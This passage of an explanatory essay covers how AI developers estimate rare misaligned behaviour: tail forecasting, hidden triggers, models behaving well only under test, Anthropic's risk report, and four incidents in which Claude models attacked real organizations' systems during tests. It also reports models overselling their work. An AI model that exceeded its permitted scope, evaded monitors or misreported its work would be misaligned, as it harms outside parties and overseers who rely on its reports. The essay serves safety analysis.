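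The method also worked on questions about whether a model would seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Here the prompts were 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as those for a medical or sales assistant. Its average error for behavior frequency was 1.05 powers of ten, compared with 4.10 for the log-normal fit. However, the questions were multiple choice, and a model's answers may differ from what it does when it can act.

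These experiments forecast at most 1,000 times beyond their samples, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend further, but checking this directly would require millions to billions of prompts. Angell and colleagues applied extreme value theory to 309 requests, each in 25 wordings, and used 30% of the prompts to forecast the rest. This was an easier test, because the unseen set was little more than twice as large as the sample and nearly every request would have had wordings in both.

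*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) keeps the forecasting method fixed and fine-tunes the model so that its tail is easier to forecast. That could make forecasts more reliable, but it also makes the forecast a training target. A model might learn to produce a neat line on the prompts that training covers while its behavior on rarer prompts stays unpredictable.

### Estimating what sampling can't reach

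Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies alignment theory, defined a more general problem called low-probability estimation in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). The tester has a model, an exact description of the input distribution, and a yes-or-no property of the output, and must estimate how often the property holds when it is too rare to show up in random samples.

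The experiments used small language models with one to four layers and inputs made of randomly chosen tokens (words or word fragments). The rare event was the model predicting one particular token as the most likely next token. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, and each method could use about as much computation as 65,536 runs of the model. For an event with a probability of one in a billion, that many random samples would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of including it.

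One group of methods searches for inputs that produce the token and corrects for the search with importance sampling. Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each sample's activations in the network's last hidden layer into a part that pushes toward the chosen token and a part that contains everything else. It treats the two parts as independent and pairs every first part with every second part, so 65,536 samples yield about 4.3 billion combinations, most of which the model never produced.

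In a talk on the work, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) reported that the search methods did best and that decomposition came second, beating plain sampling.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest tokens, the searches often found no input that worked and gave an estimate of zero. Decomposition tended to overestimate, because its two parts aren't really independent. Wu and Hilton had scored an estimate p̂ of a true probability q by

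$$\frac{q}{\hat p}-\log\frac{q}{\hat p}-1$$

This rule gives a penalty of 1.4 to an estimate ten times too high, 6.7 to one ten times too low, and infinity to an estimate of zero. To avoid infinite penalties, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real tester wouldn't know. Parulekar and Liu instead changed the scoring rule so that an estimate of zero gets a large but finite penalty, and evaluators can choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

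Their own estimator breaks a rare event into stages. If 10% of activations pass a first threshold, 10% of those pass a higher one, and so on, eight stages reach a probability of one in 100 million. At each stage the software discards the activations that fall short, copies the others and varies the copies, using a fitted model of which activations are plausible. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this estimator beat decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer one. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, decomposition could do better because it errs on the high side, which may well be the preferable error in a test for catastrophic risk.

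The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since tried to do without sampling the network's outputs. Its *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, so the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three million in total. The hard part is learning from the network's internals that the conditions exist and are independent.

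The first strong results are for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) calculates how each layer transforms the distribution of inputs. The method tracks averages, how activations vary together, and further quantities called cumulants, which describe departures from a normal distribution. In a network with four hidden layers, it used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Its typical error was under 30% for probabilities near one in 570,000, where sampling with the same amount of computation does worse than guessing zero.

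If this worked for language models, training could reduce the probability of a disaster that never appeared in any sample, which ordinary RLHF can't do directly. That is still a long way off. AIcrowd, which runs a public contest on the problem with the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says the methods break down as networks get deeper and describes trained networks as the ultimate goal. Trained networks also have structure in their weights that random networks lack. An ARC researcher writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the group doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to identify such structure and use it in an estimate.

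### What the forecasts assume

A small test can represent a billion uses only if its prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts people will send. This assumption excludes new kinds of use and attackers who adapt to the model. It can be relaxed a little. If no prompt is more than 100 times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use can be at most 100 times as high, so ten thousand tests without a failure would still limit it to 3%. But there is no such limit for a kind of prompt the test could never have included. Jones and colleagues took all their misuse prompts from one model following fixed instructions, so their forecasts describe attackers who write similar prompts.

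Extrapolation also assumes that the tail is smooth, which rules out a hidden trigger. Suppose one prompt in ten million contains a phrase that always produces a harmful answer, and the rest follow the earlier table. A test of 1,000 prompts has a one in 10,000 chance of including the phrase. Without it, extrapolating to a billion prompts would predict that the worst one produces a harmful answer once in 47 tries, when about 100 of them do so every time. The rule of three is more reliable here because it assumes nothing about the shape of the tail. After 1,000 tests without a failure, it gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, far more than the trigger causes.

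If the trigger is a future date, testers could give the model newspaper articles with false dates, but a capable model might notice inconsistent details, such as the wrong president. Hilton suggests randomizing the details the testers can't know, so that at least a few of the possible articles would be convincing. The testers would then judge the risk from the model's internals, as in relaxed adversarial training. This requires an estimator that doesn't yet exist for large trained networks.

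The 95% limit from a test and the formula for aggregate risk in use both assume that answers fail independently. Ten thousand tests might consist of 100 requests in 100 wordings each. If all wordings of a request tend to succeed or fail together, these tests give little more information than 100 independent ones, and the 95% limit is closer to 3% than to 0.03%. The aggregate formula leaves out failures with a common cause, such as a faulty update that affects every copy of a model at once.

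Finally, the model has to behave in use as it did in the test. This condition fails if the model recognizes tests and behaves better in them, or if its developers change it after testing. If a model misbehaves only when it is sure nobody is testing it, even three billion tests without a failure provide no information about its failure rate in use, and neither the rule of three nor any other forecast from observed behavior works.

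Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the forecasts after release, using the prompts people actually send. That would reduce the mismatch between test and use and give the model fewer clues that it was being tested. The forecasts would give early warning of a risk that grows gradually with the number of prompts, but not of a trigger that nobody has used yet.

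## Which statistic do developers use when they argue that a model is safe?

Test results alone can't rule out that a model behaves well only when tested. Developers still have to decide whether to train, use or release each new model, so they combine test results with arguments about what the tests may have missed. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a detailed example. It covers the models Anthropic had by July 15, including Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, called Model 2, that was slightly more capable overall.

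Anthropic defines risk as a mean, the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior that safeguards fail to stop. Like expected utility, this counts a rare disaster at its full severity. But nobody can measure most of the quantities that go into it, so Anthropic rates them in words such as "low" and "very low".

### The terms of the Risk Report

Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe, including poor effort on safety research, tampering with the training data of future models, a model copying itself to outside computers, and interference in government decisions. Its argument concentrates on misalignment that arises by accident and does harm through one of these pathways. It also claims that other pathways and deliberately engineered misalignment each add little risk.

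The main part of the risk comes from three kinds of misalignment. Known misalignment is behavior that Anthropic has already seen. Unknown severe misalignment can be pervasive, meaning that it affects a wide range of inputs, or context-dependent, meaning that it affects only particular ones. In simplified notation, the risk from these three kinds is

$$R=\sum_i P_i\,H_i\,M_i$$

where P is the probability that the models have misalignment of kind i, H is the harm to expect from it if nobody intervenes, and M is the probability that safeguards fail to stop that harm. Anthropic's ratings are roughly as follows.

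| Kind of misalignment | P: it exists | H: harm if unchecked | M: safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low (P and H together) | Low (P and H together) | Low |

Only the "high" at the top left is a direct observation. The rating next to it is based on past episodes, in which models mostly seemed to be trying too hard to finish a task and did no catastrophic damage. Those episodes are evidence about typical harm, and it takes judgment to say whether the worst future episode will resemble them.

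Tests are most informative about pervasive misalignment. If misalignment affected 1% of inputs, a test of 1,000 random inputs would miss it about once in 23,000 tries. Anthropic also argues that earlier models with similar training showed no such problem, that models it deliberately trained to be misaligned were easy to spot, and that training is unlikely to produce bad behavior that appears only after release. It says it became less confident about the second point after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

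All of this depends on Claim 1, that the models probably can't evade oversight on purpose without leaving evidence. Suppose the probability of pervasive misalignment is 10% before testing, and an assessment would miss it 5% of the time if the model can't hide it but 90% of the time if it can. After an assessment that finds nothing, the probability falls to 0.6% in the first case and 9.1% in the second. If there is a one-in-20 chance that a misaligned model could hide its misalignment, the overall probability is 1.0%, and nearly half of that comes from the possibility that the model is hiding it. More tests of the same kind would reduce the rest of the risk but barely affect that part.

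For context-dependent misalignment, Anthropic uses weaker versions of the same arguments, because a test may never include the context that triggers the misalignment. It also argues that a catastrophe would require a model to get many steps right, and that current models aren't capable enough to do that. This is a judgment about an extreme nobody has observed, and it will become less reassuring as models become more capable.

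The ratings for safeguards depend partly on a misaligned model making repeated attempts to cause harm. For reversible harm, Anthropic argues that the model would probably make several attempts, many of them where monitors could see them. A monitor would probably notice at least one, and staff would then act. If a monitor has an independent 20% chance of noticing each attempt, it has an 89% chance of noticing at least one of ten. But if the monitor makes the same mistake every time, ten attempts are no easier to notice than one. Anthropic treats irreversible harm separately because noticing a later attempt doesn't help if the first one succeeded.

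Safeguards can also fail for everyone at once. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) points out that Anthropic had overlooked an eleven-month gap in a classifier, which affected the company's rating for chemical and biological misuse. The post also notes that the misalignment rating rose from "very low" in the previous report to "low".

### What the outside reviews could check

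Three researchers at METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed the misalignment argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. Such a review can test whether the ratings follow from the evidence that Anthropic presents, but not whether that evidence is typical of all the records Anthropic holds. The terms for unknown misalignment depend heavily on whether it is typical.

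METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true because the first finding concerns expected harm and the second concerns whether a capability has reached a set level.

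### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's searches of its own records show how hard it is to turn observed failures into a rate. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 30, 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) gave a fuller account and added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed.

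In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional target's computer. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned task, but it judged the behavior reckless. It also found that the models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet.

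After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

The four incidents consisted of seven runs, because Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four of those runs. There are also several totals to divide by, so four in 481 million is only one of the possible rates.

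| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Incidents per transcript searched | 1 in 120 million |
| Attacking runs per transcript searched | 1 in 69 million |
| Attacking runs per transcript flagged | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Attacking runs in the July search, per transcript in that search | 1 in 23,500 |

The July search covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. Most of the 481 million transcripts came from elsewhere, including training environments and tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Adding millions of transcripts in which a break-in was impossible would lower the first figure further without making any model safer.

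The count of incidents is also uncertain. The search found all four known incidents again, but this is only modest evidence that it was thorough. A search that caught half of all such incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. A model used as the reviewer can also miss incidents. When Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

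Even an accurate count wouldn't give a useful average, because the failures cluster. All seven runs took place in evaluations built by one outside partner, and all had the same kind of configuration error. Suppose one test environment in 1,000 has such an error, and a model attacks real systems in 80% of the runs there and in no others. If every environment has the same number of runs, the average failure rate is 0.08%, which describes neither the faulty environment nor the other 999. Clustering also makes the sample look larger than it is, as when a test repeats the same requests in many wordings.

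A more useful number is the probability of failure given the circumstances. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. These rates are far higher than one in 120 million, though they may not carry over to real systems, since the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

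Anthropic also reran the original incidents and found a risk that counting outcomes would not have revealed. An internal research model had stopped its attack once it realized that the target was real. When Anthropic restarted it from earlier points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

Anthropic's tests before release had not included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. Such a case therefore had no weight in any average the company had calculated.

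Anthropic concludes that the incidents were more severe examples of known problems, not a new kind of misalignment. In the formula, they raise the expected harm from known misalignment. But before July nobody knew that these habits could lead to attacks on real companies, so "unknown, severe and context-dependent" would have described them at least as well. A low rating for known misalignment is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because a known fault can cause new kinds of harm in a new setting.

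### Rarely misaligned or consistently misaligned?

Anthropic's split between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment is close to the subject of a discussion that Rohan Subramani published in November. Subramani (2026), in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, asks about existential risk, often shortened to x-risk, and puts forward three claims:

1. Current AIs try to strike a reasonable balance between what their developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs they meet in practice.
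2. This will stay true up to early superintelligence.
3. Even if it always stays true, misalignment has a more than 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, because of what happens on the remaining inputs.

Subramani puts the probability of the first claim at about 90%, and that of the second at about 80% if the first is true, so the probability of both is about 72%. He believes the third claim but thinks there is a 20% chance he will change his mind within six months.

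Owen Cotton-Barratt disagrees with the third claim. He thinks most of the risk comes from AIs that consistently have large-scale unintended goals, and that rare misalignment matters because it makes such AIs more likely to exist. He guesses, without much confidence, that it doesn't more than double that chance. Doubling is the right threshold because if rare misalignment multiplies a risk by m, it contributes (m − 1)/m of the total, which exceeds half only when m is above 2. Two of the pathways in Anthropic's report suggest how rare misalignment could multiply the risk. A model that misbehaves only occasionally might plant a flaw in the code or training data of its successors, which could then be misaligned all the time.

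Daniel Kokotajlo responds to Subramani's first claim by asking whether it is also true of human slaves. The comparison suggests that good behavior on nearly every occasion is weak evidence about aims. People under coercion may obey almost every day and still want something very different. An AI could likewise have a consistently bad aim and act on it only when it had a real chance of success. If one input in a billion offered such a chance, the AI would behave well on 99.9999999% of inputs. Subramani's first claim would seem to be true of this AI, even though it would be among those that Cotton-Barratt fears most.

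A more ordinary objection to the first claim is that a model could do what people want on the vast majority of inputs, most of which are easy, and fail much more often on the work that matters most. Weighting each input by what is at stake would then give a lower score than counting inputs equally. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, and says this happens mostly on larger and more difficult tasks.

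Anthropic's ratings don't show which kind of misalignment is more dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that pervasive misalignment has a probability of 0.5%, would cause 100 units of harm and would get past safeguards 40% of the time. Its expected harm is then 0.2 units. Context-dependent misalignment with a probability of 20%, a harm of 5 units and a 20% chance of getting past safeguards also has an expected harm of 0.2 units. These numbers are all compatible with the ratings in the table, and changing any one of them by a factor of ten would make one kind's expected harm ten times the other's.

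The practical responses differ more clearly. If the main danger is that a model has a consistently bad goal, developers need evidence about its goals, which they can't get by counting its good answers. If the main danger is rare misbehavior without such a goal, they can search for the conditions that trigger it and limit the damage from any single failure.

### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI's recent approach relies heavily on limiting damage. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new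 and complex behavior emerges at each level of capability.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, the company trains frontier models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A model has to pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

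Anthropic's argument multiplies the probability of misalignment by its consequences, whereas these measures are meant to hold however often a model misbehaves. If containment works, a developer doesn't need to know whether the failure rate is one in a thousand or one in a billion. As with red-teaming, though, failing to find a way out doesn't prove that none exists.

The 35 seconds is a true upper limit on only one part of the delay, because someone first has to notice the problem and order the halt. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and the company didn't find the January one until August. A fast halt would have made little difference without a monitor that alerted someone during the run. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch the behavior seen in these incidents, which is encouraging, although it designed and tested them after the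 incidents.

Containment is also easiest to maintain during research. A released model can't stay contained, because customers want models that can browse the web, send messages and change files. For release, OpenAI describes protections against misuse and misalignment "at scale", and the case for safety again depends on how often those protections fail, whether they fail together, and how much harm one failure can do.
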